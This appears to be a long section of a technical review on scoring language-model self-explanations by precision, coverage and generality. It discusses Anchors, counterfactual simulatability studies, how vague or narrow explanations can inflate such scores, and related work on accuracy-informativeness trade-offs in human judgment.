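An older measure of breadth is the share of inputs an explanation applies to. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) uses this measure for if-then rules. In one example, a classifier rates "This movie is not bad" as positive, and the rule is that any sentence containing both "not" and "bad" will get the same rating. Hase and Bansal later tested this rule-finding method on students.

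For a rule R that explains the model's output on an input x, the two scores are:

precision(R) = E[1{M(z) = M(x)}], with z drawn from D(z | R)

coverage(R) = E[R(z)], with z drawn from D

- D is a distribution of inputs, which for text comes from replacing words in x at random.
- R(z) is 1 if z meets all the conditions of the rule and 0 otherwise.
- D(z | R) is the same distribution restricted to inputs that meet the conditions.

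Precision is therefore how often the model's output stays the same when the rule applies, and coverage is how often the rule applies at all. Anchors looks for the rule with the highest coverage among those whose precision is at least τ, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95 and δ to 0.05. The search works like this:

1. Start with an empty rule, which applies to every input and so has a coverage of 1.
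2. Create candidate rules by adding one condition that x meets, such as the presence of one of its words.
3. Estimate each candidate's precision by running the model on random inputs that meet its conditions, and keep the ten best candidates.
4. If any of these pass the precision threshold, record the one with the highest coverage.
5. Extend the remaining candidates by another condition and repeat. Discard any candidate with less coverage than the recorded rule, because extra conditions can never increase coverage.

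The search always finds a rule, since one that matches only x itself has perfect precision. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, an earlier version of the work, call such a rule trivial to get and useless. Maximising coverage steers the search away from it.

Rules with high precision can differ widely in coverage. Across three datasets and three kinds of classifier, average precision on unseen cases was 93% to 99.7%, but average coverage ranged from 1.1% to 28.6%. Low coverage can result from the classifier's behavior rather than a flaw in the explanation. In one case, a classifier gave a 57% chance that a man earned more than $50,000, and almost any change to his record would have changed its prediction. The rule needed nine conditions because no broader rule would have been accurate.

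Ribeiro and colleagues also measured coverage with 26 participants, who could answer "I don't know" when asked to predict the classifier's output. On the income data, participants without explanations made predictions 80% of the time and were right in 55% of those cases. After seeing one rule, they made predictions 43% of the time and were always right. An explanation can therefore help people by showing them when not to guess, so a fall in this kind of coverage may be an improvement.

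### Why free text needs a different measure

Coverage is a share of inputs, so measuring it requires a fixed distribution of inputs. For income records, the other rows of the dataset can serve as that distribution. Choosing one for text is harder, even for Anchors. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), which speeds up the method and applies it to the language model Llama 3, defines coverage over altered versions of the input being explained. A coverage of 12% then means 12% of inputs near the original, and those inputs may be a tiny part of what users ask. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023), computing coverage may be infeasible when no collection of texts is available, so the default software looks for the shortest rule instead.

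Coverage is even harder to use when a chatbot's explanation is in ordinary prose, because there is no obvious distribution of all the questions one could ask. In a broad sample, hardly any questions would be about whether birds can fly, so "Sparrows can fly" and "All birds can fly" would both have a coverage close to zero. Somebody also has to judge whether a prose explanation applies to each question, whereas a program can check for a list of required words.

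Chen and colleagues avoid the first problem by having a model write questions to suit each explanation, but the share of simulatable questions then no longer measures coverage. Because the questions were written to be predictable, the 59% share they found on StrategyQA is weak evidence of how often the explanations would apply to questions from real users. Generality can replace coverage without a fixed pool of questions, but it ignores how many questions the explanation makes predictable.

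Where a suitable pool of questions exists, coverage is easier to interpret. Over the ten questions in the sparrow example, it is 0.2 for A, 0.7 for B and C, and 0 for D, a much more sensible ranking than word overlap gives. A company that runs a medical chatbot could calculate coverage over a sample of its patients' questions to estimate how often an explanation is likely to apply, although a hundred patients asking the same thing would count as a hundred separate cases.

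## What experiments with the two scores found

Most of the evidence on the two scores comes from the original study by Chen and colleagues and the extension to longer outputs by Limpijankit and colleagues. Both tested older models, so their numbers are a poor guide to current systems. The studies are still useful for seeing how the scores behave and whether an explanation must lose precision to gain generality.

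### The founding study

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on answering yes/no questions from StrategyQA and choosing the more helpful of two replies from the Stanford Human Preference dataset. Each model gave both chain-of-thought explanations, written before its answer, and post-hoc explanations, written after it. The researchers expected the chain-of-thought explanations to be more precise because the model can use its written reasoning when it answers.

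The human simulators were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who had answered at least 9 of 11 questions correctly in a qualifying exam. Three of them judged each counterfactual, and they still disagreed a lot. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.50 on StrategyQA and only 0.27 on the preference task.

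Before comparing models, the researchers checked that precision can detect a bad explanation. They took StrategyQA questions that the model had answered correctly and made it justify the opposite answer. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, which is worse than random guessing. The result is reassuring, but the test was easy to pass because the model had to justify an answer it hadn't chosen, and real explanations differ in subtler ways.

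They also checked whether a language model could stand in for the human simulators:

| Agreement (kappa) | Between humans | Humans and GPT-3.5 | Humans and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Preference task | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. It also tended to disagree with them on the counterfactuals where they disagreed with one another (a correlation of 0.40 over 1,532 counterfactuals). The researchers therefore used GPT-4 as the simulator for the preference task and kept human simulators for StrategyQA.

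They therefore relied on GPT-4 for the task on which people agreed least. They suggest that GPT-4's judgments on this task are less noisy than human ones, because its agreement with people (a kappa of 0.30) was slightly higher than people's agreement with each other (0.27). But if human disagreement were only noise around a shared reading of the explanation, a simulator that always gave that reading should reach a kappa of about 0.5 with each person (the square root of 0.27). GPT-4's kappa was lower, so it probably made errors of its own.

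Later work gives more reason for caution. In Hong and Roth's human study, GPT-4.1 and the participants made the same yes/no prediction only about 57% of the time, with or without the explanation. Some of that disagreement must come from participants who had to guess. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found that model simulators seem to predict mostly from their own knowledge of the task, and that explanations change their predictions little.

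### Precision in the founding study

The main results were:

| Precision | GPT-3.5, chain of thought | GPT-3.5, post-hoc | GPT-4, chain of thought | GPT-4, post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 77.3% | 76.8% | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| Preference task | 86.3% | 85.2% | 93.0% | 91.5% |

Chen and colleagues describe a precision of about 80% as low, since both tasks have only two possible answers and random guessing would score 50%. GPT-4's explanations were more precise than GPT-3.5's by 5.5 points on StrategyQA and 6.5 on the preference task. The two models differ in more than size, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale.

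Chain-of-thought explanations had no clear advantage over post-hoc ones. Averaged over the two models, post-hoc explanations scored 1.2 points higher on StrategyQA, and chain-of-thought explanations scored 1.3 points higher on the preference task. (The paper's text swaps these two differences, but both are small.) The researchers suggest that the written reasoning may not match the model's internal reasoning. A less worrying possibility is that a chain of thought does determine the model's answer, but the model writes a different chain, with different considerations, for the next question. Even if the first chain accurately explained the first answer, it would then be a poor guide to the second.

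To find out how much room there was for improvement, the researchers also had people explain their own answers to StrategyQA questions. GPT-4 wrote counterfactuals for these explanations, the same people answered them, and the researchers compared the answers with a simulator's predictions. The human explanations had a precision of 91.5%, compared with 82.8% for GPT-4's explanations for the same questions.

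Part of that difference may come from the rule that the simulator fills gaps in an explanation with ordinary human knowledge, which human explainers mostly share but a model may not. The comparison also measures only precision, so people may have scored higher partly by writing narrower explanations.

### Correlations with plausibility and generality

The four combinations of model and method gave four explanations for every question. Chen and colleagues ranked these four by precision and by plausibility, then measured how well the two rankings correlated. The correlation averaged 0.02 over all questions, compared with 0.38 between different raters' plausibility scores. The researchers concluded that training models to produce explanations people approve of may not improve precision.

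The same procedure gave a correlation between precision and generality of −0.01 to 0.02 on StrategyQA and 0.01 to 0.05 on the preference task, depending on the similarity measure. There was no sign that more general explanations were either more or less precise.

The researchers also note that the correlation was statistically significant for fewer than 3% of questions, but this adds no support to their conclusion. Four explanations can be ranked in 24 ways, so two unrelated rankings will match perfectly one time in 24 and be exact opposites equally often. Even a perfect correlation therefore has a two-sided p-value of about 0.08, so an exact test could never have reached the usual 0.05 threshold.

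The average over all questions is better evidence. A strong relationship should have shown up in it, but a moderate one might not have, partly because the precision scores are so noisy. Both models also worked from the same sample explanations, which were short chains of facts such as "Hamsters are prey animals. Prey are food for predators." So the four explanations for each question probably varied little in breadth, which makes a correlation hard to detect.

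### News summaries and medical advice

Limpijankit and colleagues chose two tasks that they expected to differ in both scores. In the first, models summarised news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. In the second, models answered patients' questions from Taiwan e-Hospital, a health advice website.

The human evaluation covered one model, GPT-4 Turbo. For each task and type of explanation, the plan was to test 15 explanations with three counterfactuals each. Three student volunteers per task, from a university language-processing lab, marked which units of an explanation appeared in each counterfactual and which appeared in the model's new output. Precision here is the share of units that reappear in the output.

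| GPT-4 Turbo, human evaluation | Generality | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| News, chain of thought | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| News, post-hoc | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Medical, chain of thought | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Medical, post-hoc | 0.26 | 0.59 |

Each row has at most 15 explanations, so the differences between chain-of-thought and post-hoc explanations could easily be due to chance. The difference between the tasks is much larger. A reader could expect more than 80% of the points in a news explanation to appear in the next summary, compared with a little over half for a medical explanation.

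The generator also wrote usable counterfactuals more often for news articles than for medical questions. The paper reports that 74 of 76 news articles were simulatable (though its breakdown adds up to 78), compared with only 52 of 90 medical questions. All 38 failed medical questions contained only some of the patient details in the explanation, and the rule requires all of them. The rule also lowers the generality of medical explanations, because the questions that pass it all describe patients with the same symptoms.

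### Can the medical scores be trusted?

GPT-4 Turbo split the explanations into units, and the annotators checked its work. It split 96% of the news explanations correctly but only 57% of the medical ones (17 of 30). Of the 13 it got wrong, it left something out in eight, extracted something wrongly in four, and did both in one. For example, it listed "possible heat-induced asthma" as a symptom the patient had reported, when the explanation had offered it as a possible cause.

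Limpijankit and colleagues nevertheless argue that medical precision is low because the model doesn't normally follow its explanations. When they showed the model its original explanation as it answered the counterfactuals, precision rose to 1.00. They conclude from this that the scoring works.

The check shows that an output that follows the explanation gets full marks, but it can't rule out every fault in the scoring. Suppose GPT-4 Turbo had wrongly listed a possible cause as one of the suggestions. A model with the explanation in view would probably repeat the cause, and the unit would count as a success. Without the explanation, the model might give exactly the advice it had described and leave out the cause, and the same unit would count as a failure.

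A new patient may also mention something that ought to change the advice. In the researchers' example, a model might tell a person with occasional chest pain during exercise to exercise less intensely and warm up properly. If the person adds that they have started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the model might instead tell them to stop taking it. The original explanation covers every symptom, so the question counts as simulatable, but the prediction fails because the explanation had no reason to mention the supplement. Some of the lost precision may therefore come from the model sensibly changing its advice.

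Annotator disagreement is a smaller concern. The average kappa between humans was 0.54 for news and 0.74 for medicine, so people agreed more on medicine, the task with the worse scores. Between humans and GPT-4 Turbo, the average was 0.61 for news and 0.65 for medicine.

The researchers took this as sufficient reason to let GPT-4 Turbo do the annotation in a larger evaluation of three models, with 50 explanations and five counterfactuals each:

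| Model and method | News: generality | News: precision | Medical: generality | Medical: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chain of thought | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, post-hoc | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4, post-hoc | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.3, chain of thought | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
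| Llama 3.3, post-hoc | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.66 |

The gap between the tasks appeared again for all three models, although the medical figures still depend on GPT-4 Turbo's unreliable splitting. For news, chain-of-thought explanations were more precise than post-hoc ones for every model, the opposite of the human evaluation result. For medicine, post-hoc explanations were more precise in both evaluations.

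The difference between chain-of-thought and post-hoc explanations on the medical task may come from the prompts. The chain-of-thought prompt asked for an explanation with several next steps, followed by a concise suggestion. A model that follows this prompt may list five steps and then recommend three, so its explanation includes steps that even its first answer leaves out. In the post-hoc condition, the model explained a suggestion it had already made, so it had less reason to add steps.

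Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models explain themselves better on tasks that need a skill, such as summarising, than on tasks that need knowledge, such as medicine. This may be right, but they tested only one task of each kind, and the two differ in many other ways. The explanations for the news summaries made general points, such as that a summary should include the key event, which most summaries would do anyway. Neither this study nor the founding one included a comparison with predictions made without an explanation. Mayne and colleagues later made that comparison, with language models as the predictors.

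### Do the scores trade off?

In two studies, the task with more general explanations also had more precise ones, even though a broad claim has more chances to be wrong. Medical explanations scored lower on both measures in the study by Limpijankit and colleagues, who had chosen their tasks expecting these explanations to apply to fewer cases but potentially be more precise. In the founding study, the preference task scored higher than StrategyQA on both precision (89.0% against 79.8%) and generality (0.65 against 0.30 with cosine similarity).

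These comparisons are compatible with a trade-off between precision and generality, because a trade-off concerns the explanations available to one explainer with a fixed ability to describe its own behaviour. Suppose a model can accurately describe how it answers questions about garden birds but not about other birds. It can give a correct explanation that covers only garden birds, or explain its answers with "All birds can fly" and mislead people about penguins. A model that can describe its own behaviour better can use "Birds fly unless their kind is flightless", which is just as general and always right in the sparrow example. Each model could have to trade one score against the other, and the second would still do better on both.

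Besides the breadth of the explanations, the tasks differ in how predictable the model is, how the generator writes questions, what counts as a correct prediction and how the explanations were prompted. For the news task, the researchers told models to avoid any details of the article and warned that they would be "HEAVILY penalized if the explanation is too specific". For the medical task, they asked for an account of the particular patient's situation. The difference in generality is therefore partly a result of these instructions, and it can't show how broad the explanations would have been without them.

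Comparing scores across tasks can be misleading, as the larger evaluation shows. Generality and precision have a correlation of +0.77 over all 12 pairs of scores in the table above, but −0.32 within the news task and −0.44 within the medical task. The positive correlation comes entirely from differences between the tasks. The negative correlations aren't good evidence of a trade-off, because each is based on only six pairs and the medical generality scores only range from 0.19 to 0.21.

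Comparing the two explanation methods within a single model is a more direct test of whether precision and generality trade off, but the results are mixed. When GPT-4 switched from chain-of-thought to post-hoc explanations of its news summaries, generality rose from 0.59 to 0.65 and precision fell from 0.84 to 0.78, which is consistent with a trade-off. The same switch lowered both scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and raised both in the human evaluation of medical advice.

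The near-zero correlation in the original study is better evidence, because that study compared explanations of the same question. But it mixed explanations from two models that may differ in how well they can describe themselves, and nobody asked either model to vary how broad its explanations were.

An explanation that overgeneralises can have low precision. *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model was asked whether there would be a fourth season of the television series *The Flash*. The model explained that the show had run for three seasons and that shows are typically cancelled after three. None of the predictions drawn from this explanation matched the model's other answers, so its precision was 0. Either a narrower explanation or a more accurate general one would have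 avoided the mistake.

Adding an explanation where there was none can also increase breadth without lowering accuracy, as it did when GPT-3.5 Turbo predicted GPT-4's answers in Hong and Roth's experiment. With GPT-4.1 as the predictor, explanations raised the share of questions on which it made a prediction by 17 points on average, and the accuracy of those predictions by about 3 points. These results compare having an explanation with having none, so a broad explanation could still be less accurate than a narrow one.

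A direct test would be to ask one model for a narrow and a broad explanation of the same answer, and score them on the same pool of questions. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) did something similar with a different measure in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*. They inserted a word into a model's input and recorded whether its answer changed and whether its explanation mentioned the word. They also prompted the same models for concise or comprehensive explanations.

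A more comprehensive explanation can mention more of the words that changed the answer, but it is also likely to mention more of the words that made no difference. An explanation that repeats the whole input mentions every important word but doesn't show which ones were important. Siegel and colleagues therefore plot the share of important words mentioned against the share of unimportant words mentioned. Each prompt gives one point, and they score the model by the area under the curve through its points. A model can't raise this score just by writing more or less, because its explanations have to better distinguish important words from unimportant ones.

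By this measure, larger and more capable models did better. The study counts mentions of words, so it doesn't establish that precision and generality behave the same way. But it shows how there can be a trade-off for each model even when better models do better overall, so neither the low medical scores nor the correlation across tasks can establish whether precision and generality trade off.

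## How vague and overly specific explanations exploit the scores

An explanation can score well while telling people very little about the model. A model that habitually restates its answer or speaks in generalities can get such a score without trying to cheat. The sparrow example is simple enough to show where the undeserved points come from.

### Scoring the four explanations

Generality needs a similarity measure. Suppose a good one gives two rewordings of the same question a similarity of 0.95, questions about two different birds 0.6, and any other pair 0.4. The scores are then:

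| Explanation | Questions settled | Precision | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Sparrows can fly." | 2 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| B: "Birds fly unless their kind is flightless." | 7 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| C: "All birds can fly." | 7 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| D: "I weigh the relevant facts about the animal." | 0 | Undefined | Undefined |

A's generality comes from a single pair of nearly identical questions. The seven questions that B and C settle form 21 pairs, with an average similarity of 0.62. Anyone who sees both the precision and generality scores can tell that A is too narrow and that C is often wrong.

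Explanations like A do occur. In an example from Chen and colleagues' prompts, a model is asked whether citrus can grow in Ulaanbaatar, and its whole explanation is "Citrus trees can grow in Ulaanbaatar." When the next question is about palm trees, the simulator is supposed to decline to predict.

### Vague, overbroad and overly specific

C and D have different faults, though people might call both "too general". Counting the patterns of behaviour that each explanation rules out shows the difference. Ten yes/no questions allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of answers. D is vague because it rules out none of them. A is overly specific because it fixes only two answers and allows any answers to the questions about other animals, which leaves 256 patterns. B and C each fix seven answers and leave 8 patterns. The model's actual answers are among B's 8 but not among C's. C is overbroad, meaning that it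 makes a definite claim that is false in some of the cases it covers.

Each fault needs a different correction. A needs a more general claim, C needs an exception, and D needs to make a claim. Asking a model to be "less specific" could therefore turn A into B, C or D.

An explanation can also be broad but rather vague. Limpijankit and colleagues gave their models a sample explanation for summarising a story about a kidney donor. It begins with advice to highlight "the subject's key decision or action". This advice applies to many news stories, but almost any summary of such a story would mention the key decision, so it rules out few of the summaries a model might plausibly write.

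A specific explanation can also be inaccurate. *Would this change your answer?* trained models to explain their behaviour and tested the explanations with five simulators, ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8. The trained models made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. These claims improved the weak simulators' predictions but worsened those of the strong simulators, presumably because the strong ones already predicted better on their own.

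### Three rules for undetermined questions

D's score depends entirely on what the experimenter does when an explanation leaves the answer open. There are three obvious rules:

- **Leave the question out.** Chen and colleagues do this. D leads to no predictions and gets no score.
- **Accept any answer that the explanation leaves possible.** D always leaves both yes and no possible, so it is right ten times out of ten. The set-valued formula of Limpijankit and colleagues would give this result if they didn't also require the set of predicted answers to be much smaller than the full range.
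- **Make the simulator guess.** A simulator who knows that bats fly and dogs don't can get all ten right after reading D, because the model happens to answer every question correctly.

The table shows the share of correct predictions under each rule. In the last column, the simulator follows the explanation when the explanation determines the answer, and otherwise relies on its own knowledge.

| Explanation | Leave out | Accept any possible answer | Guess, knowing about animals |
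|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| D | Undefined | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the last two columns all ten questions count, so all four explanations also have the same generality, 0.50. D ties with B on both scores, and C comes last. Under the second rule, an explanation loses points only by making a claim that turns out to be wrong, and no answer the model could give would count against D. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which discusses how to check text descriptions of a model's internal activity, argues that a check has to be able to refute an explanation, or else almost anything can pass as one.

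When the simulator has to guess, D's marks come from what the simulator already knows. A simulator who knew nothing about animals and tossed a coin would get only about five out of ten with D. But that simulator couldn't use B either, since B only helps someone who knows which animals are birds and which birds are flightless. A simulator who knows this would probably have predicted the same answers without B, so some researchers compare predictions made with and without the explanation.

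### How much a simulator can score without help

Poché and colleagues measured how well language models can use their own knowledge to predict a text classifier's labels, such as the professions one classifier guessed from short biographies. Some language models received only a description of the task and the names of the labels, with no explanations or examples, and still scored above 0.7 on several datasets. The classifier had mislabelled half of the test texts, so always giving the correct label would score 0.5. To reach 0.7, a language model must also reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes.

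The quality of the explanation hardly mattered because simulators could already predict so much without one. To explain the label "dentist", one method produced words such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth" as evidence for it, while another produced "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor" as evidence against it. Simulators averaged 0.712 with either method on the set of labels that included dentists, physicians and surgeons. Explanations made the clearest difference when the labels were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

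Hiding the labels behind names like "Class_0" keeps the simulator from answering from general knowledge, but it lets explanations score well by revealing what the names stand for. Poché and colleagues found that the best-scoring concept explanations did only this, for example by associating Class_0 with "surgeon". They contained no information about how the classifier chose its labels.

People can also predict well without an explanation. Participants in Hong and Roth's study had to predict yes or no every time. On the questions that only changed the strength of a word, they predicted 82% of GPT-4's answers correctly before seeing any explanation, and explanations raised this by only two points. An explanation as empty as D would probably have scored about 82%.

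### The argument for reporting both scores

The case for using precision and generality together has four premises.

Precision alone rewards saying little. An explainer can raise precision by dropping any claim that is right less often than the rest. Adding an exception for penguins to "All birds can fly" raises the explanation's precision from 4/7 to 4/6, as long as it then makes no prediction about penguins. Leaving out ostriches as well gives 4/5, and leaving out kiwis gives 4/4. The explainer could then drop eagles and gulls too, which leaves A, without lowering its precision.

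This premise is slightly too strong. "Penguins can fly" is as narrow as A, but its precision is 0. Dropping correct claims from an explanation also lowers its precision if wrong ones remain. More precisely, an explainer usually only needs to restate the original answer to get a perfect score. Some narrow explanations are also honest, because the model's behaviour is irregular and any broader claim would be false.

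The second premise is that an explanation can score high on generality alone by seeming to apply widely. If the simulator is strict, the explanation must also make definite claims about varied cases, though the claims need not be true. "All animals can fly" and "No animal can fly" both settle all ten questions, so both have a generality of 0.50, which is higher than B's. D sounds as if it covers every animal, but it has no generality when the experimenter leaves out the questions it doesn't settle.

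According to the third premise, reporting both scores exposes A and C. This is true in the first table, but only if the similarity measure recognises paraphrases and somebody asks about flightless birds. Another problem is that "All animals can fly" beats "All birds can fly" on both precision and generality, even though it is a much less plausible belief. Its precision is 0.60, the same as a person would get by answering yes to every question, because the model answers yes to six of the ten.

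The last premise is that the two scores expose D only if the experimenter handles undetermined questions strictly, but even strictness may not be enough. If the experimenter leaves these questions out, D gets no score and drops out of the average. Suppose a model explains ten answers, five with a precision of 0.9 and five with a precision of 0.5, for an average of 0.7. If the model replaced the five worse explanations with D, the average would rise to 0.9, although its users would know less than before. This is another reason to report how many explanations led to no predictions.

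The choice of questions can also hide an explanation's vagueness. *Self-CTRL* points out that a vague rule about refusals may score the same as a precise one if the model complies with every request in the test.

The argument still supports reporting both scores, since either one alone is much easier to exploit. But it doesn't show that an explanation with two high scores is good.

### A list of individual answers

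Suppose the model had explained its answer about sparrows like this: "Sparrows, eagles, gulls, bats and bees can fly. Penguins, ostriches, kiwis and dogs cannot."

This list settles all ten questions correctly. Its precision is 1.00 and its generality is 0.50, so it matches B on one score and beats it on the other. It is compatible with only one of the 1,024 patterns of answers. But the list is just nine explanations like A put together, so it doesn't help anyone predict what the model will say about owls or emus, while B settles both.

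The list defeats much of the purpose of the test. Chen and colleagues wanted explanations that apply to new inputs partly because it is tedious to read a separate explanation for every input, and the list only puts those separate explanations in one place. If the model had simply memorised a fact about each animal, though, the list might be the most accurate description available, and a reader who only cares about those nine animals would need nothing more.

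Writing the questions to suit the explanation makes the problem worse, because a generator given the list is likely to write questions about the animals on it. It is better to choose the questions without looking at the explanation. If the new questions were about owls, herons, emus, butterflies and cats, the list would let a reader predict none of the answers, and B would let them predict three. Limiting the explanation's length would also help, but it would penalise models whose behaviour needs a long description.

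Siegel and colleagues analyse a similar trick. In an older version of their word-insertion test, an explanation only has to mention the word that changed the answer, so one that repeats the whole input always passes. They call a score α-gameable if a model can reach α even when the words it mentions are statistically unrelated to the words that affect its answers. The older test is 1-gameable, so an explanation can get a perfect score while giving no information about which words mattered. A version that uses the correlation between how influential words are and whether the explanation mentions them is at most 0-gameable, because a model can get a positive correlation on average only by mentioning influential words more often than others.

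The same idea applies to predictions. If the experimenter accepts any possible answer, precision is 1-gameable, because any model can produce D. If the experimenter leaves undetermined questions out, A gets nearly the same result, since anyone who has seen the original answer could write it. But nobody could write the list without knowing how the model answers nine questions. The list contains plenty of information about the model, but not in a form that extends to new cases. A score can therefore be hard to game in this sense and still favour lists.

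The method Limpijankit and colleagues use for long outputs has the opposite bias, because an explanation applies to a new input only if the input contains every unit of the explanation. If each unit independently has an 80% chance of appearing in a new article, an explanation with three units applies to about 51% of articles and one with ten units to about 11%. Under this rule, the list of animals would apply to no ordinary question, because none mentions all nine.

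The same method can reward padding, however. If an explanation has three units and the model's new summary includes two of them, its precision is 0.67. Adding three units that almost every news story and summary contain, such as who was involved, raises the precision to 5/6, or 0.83, and the explanation still applies to nearly as many articles.

### The cost of leaving questions out

Leaving out undetermined questions is the best of the three rules because it is the only one that gives D no credit. But it works only if simulators decline to predict when they should, which is hard to get right.

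Chen and colleagues show the simulator seven worked examples, and in three of them it declines to predict the model's answer. In one of these, the model answered that Marco Rubio doesn't have a close relationship with Allah because he is a Christian, and the new question is whether Barack Obama is a Christian. The simulator should decline, even though it could presumably answer correctly, because the explanation has no bearing on Obama's religion. In another example, the model answered that French toast contains eggs, milk and bread, and that goats produce milk. The new question is whether a goat could supply all the ingredients. The simulator should predict no, using the background knowledge that goats don't produce eggs or bread.

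So the simulator may use its knowledge to connect a question to the explanation, but not to replace the explanation. This distinction is sensible, but people apply it differently. Someone who thinks the lifespans of monkeys and humans settle the question about turtles and sharks might also let D settle the one about dogs, on the grounds that the relevant fact about dogs is that they have no wings. The two cases aren't quite alike, because the monkey explanation at least names the relevant fact. Evidence that the model compared turtles and sharks by size would count against that explanation, but no similar evidence could count against D.

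Disagreement between simulators is a nuisance, but it can also be a sign that an explanation is vague. *Self-CTRL* uses judges with different ethical outlooks partly because they should agree about precise rules but may disagree about vague ones like "I aim to be a good and respectful model".

Some tasks let simulators fall back on their own judgment. In the preference task used by Chen and colleagues, a typical sample explanation is that one reply covers more arguments and is therefore more comprehensive. To apply this to two new replies, the simulator has to decide which is more comprehensive, and it may simply choose the one it thinks is better. That choice will often match the model's. For example, one sample question compares detailed advice about adding blueberries to a cake with a reply from someone who only wants to follow the discussion, and a simulator could predict the model's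 preference without an explanation. This might partly explain why precision was so high on that task.

Even a simulator that is free to decline may rarely do so. Hong and Roth gave GPT-4.1 this option when it predicted GPT-4's answers. One set of questions included extra facts, as in "Given that this animal is a large wild tiger, is it a good pet?" Without any explanation, GPT-4.1 made a prediction for 96% of these questions, and 85% of its predictions were correct. With GPT-4's chain-of-thought explanations, the figures were 97% and 86%. D could probably have achieved a precision of about 0.85 here, because GPT-4.1 could usually predict the answer from the question alone. When the new question only replaced a key term with a related one, GPT-4.1 made a prediction without an explanation 42.5% of the time.

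One remedy is to ask questions where the simulator would mispredict the model if it relied on its own knowledge. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* keeps only those generated questions where the simulator's own answer differs from that of the model under test, so a simulator that just gave its own answer would be wrong every time. Poché and colleagues similarly recommend including more of the model's mistakes. However, the score then covers only cases where the two answers differ, which may be a small part of what users ask, and those cases depend on which simulator is used. In the sparrow example, no questions would be left, because the model and any well-informed simulator give the same answers to all ten.

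Strict exclusion also discourages honest hedging. "Most birds can fly" is true, and a reader would reasonably expect the model to say that gulls can fly. But the explanation doesn't strictly imply that answer, so a strict simulator declines to predict and the explanation gets no score. "All birds can fly" is an overstatement, but it gets a score because it implies an answer about gulls. To reward the more careful explanation, the simulator would have to report a probability for each answer instead of choosing one or declining.

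## Combining correctness and breadth in one score

Precision and generality can rank explanations differently. In the sparrow example, B ("Birds fly unless their kind is flightless") does well on both, but A ("Sparrows can fly") is more precise and less general than C ("All birds can fly"). Choosing between A and C means deciding how many errors the extra breadth is worth. Psychologists have studied how people make a similar tradeoff when they give estimates, and researchers who describe neurons in AI models have tried many formulas for it.

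### Accuracy and informativeness in human judgment

A person who is unsure of a number can give a wide range, which is more likely to contain the right answer, or a narrow one, which is more useful if it is right. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, called this a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. In three studies, participants ranked estimates by preference, and their rankings supported an additive model, in which accuracy and informativeness each contribute to an estimate's quality, so enough of one can make up for a lack of the other.

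In one example from the third study in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997), respondents saw two estimates of the number of United Nations member countries in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300", and learned that the correct answer was 159. About 90% preferred "140–150", although only "50–300" contained the answer.

The model measures inaccuracy as the distance from the true answer to the middle of the range, divided by the width of the range. This gives 1.4 for "140–150" and 0.06 for "50–300". The narrow estimate is much less accurate on this measure, so under the model people must have preferred it because it was more informative. But the middles of the two ranges, 145 and 175, are 14 and 16 away from the truth. Respondents may have chosen the range with the closer middle, so this pair alone is weak evidence that they valued informativeness.

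People also give narrow ranges when the instructions call for wide ones. Yaniv and Foster asked 43 people for ranges that they were 95% sure contained the answer, and only 43% of the ranges did. The median respondent would have needed ranges 17 times as wide to be right 95% of the time. Yaniv and Foster suggest that people are trying to be useful, because a listener would learn almost nothing from a range that wide. Psychologists usually call the narrow ranges overconfidence.

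Accuracy alone can also hide a loss of information. *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer, 2002) describes an earlier experiment on people's memories of a filmed robbery. About 90% of their statements were correct both soon after the film and 40 days later, but they kept up that accuracy by becoming vaguer.

### A formula for good guesses

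Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, propose a formula for the trade-off. In their example, Latif has to choose between four law schools, and past applicants with the same choice went to Yale (38%), Harvard (30%), Stanford (20%) and NYU (12%). "Yale" is a natural guess about where he will go, even though it is probably wrong. "Yale or Harvard" is natural too, but "Yale or Stanford" is odd. They value a guess p like this:

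expected value = P(p) × J^Q

- P(p) is the probability that the guess is true.
- Q is the share of the possible answers that the guess rules out, which is 3/4 for "Yale" and 1/2 for "Yale or Harvard".
- J is a number, at least 1, for how much the guesser values informativeness.

A false guess is worth nothing, however close it is. The best guess depends on J:

| J | Best guess |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1.67 | Any of the four |
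| 1.67 to 2.80 | Yale, Harvard or Stanford |
| 2.80 to 10.25 | Yale or Harvard |
| Above 10.25 | Yale |

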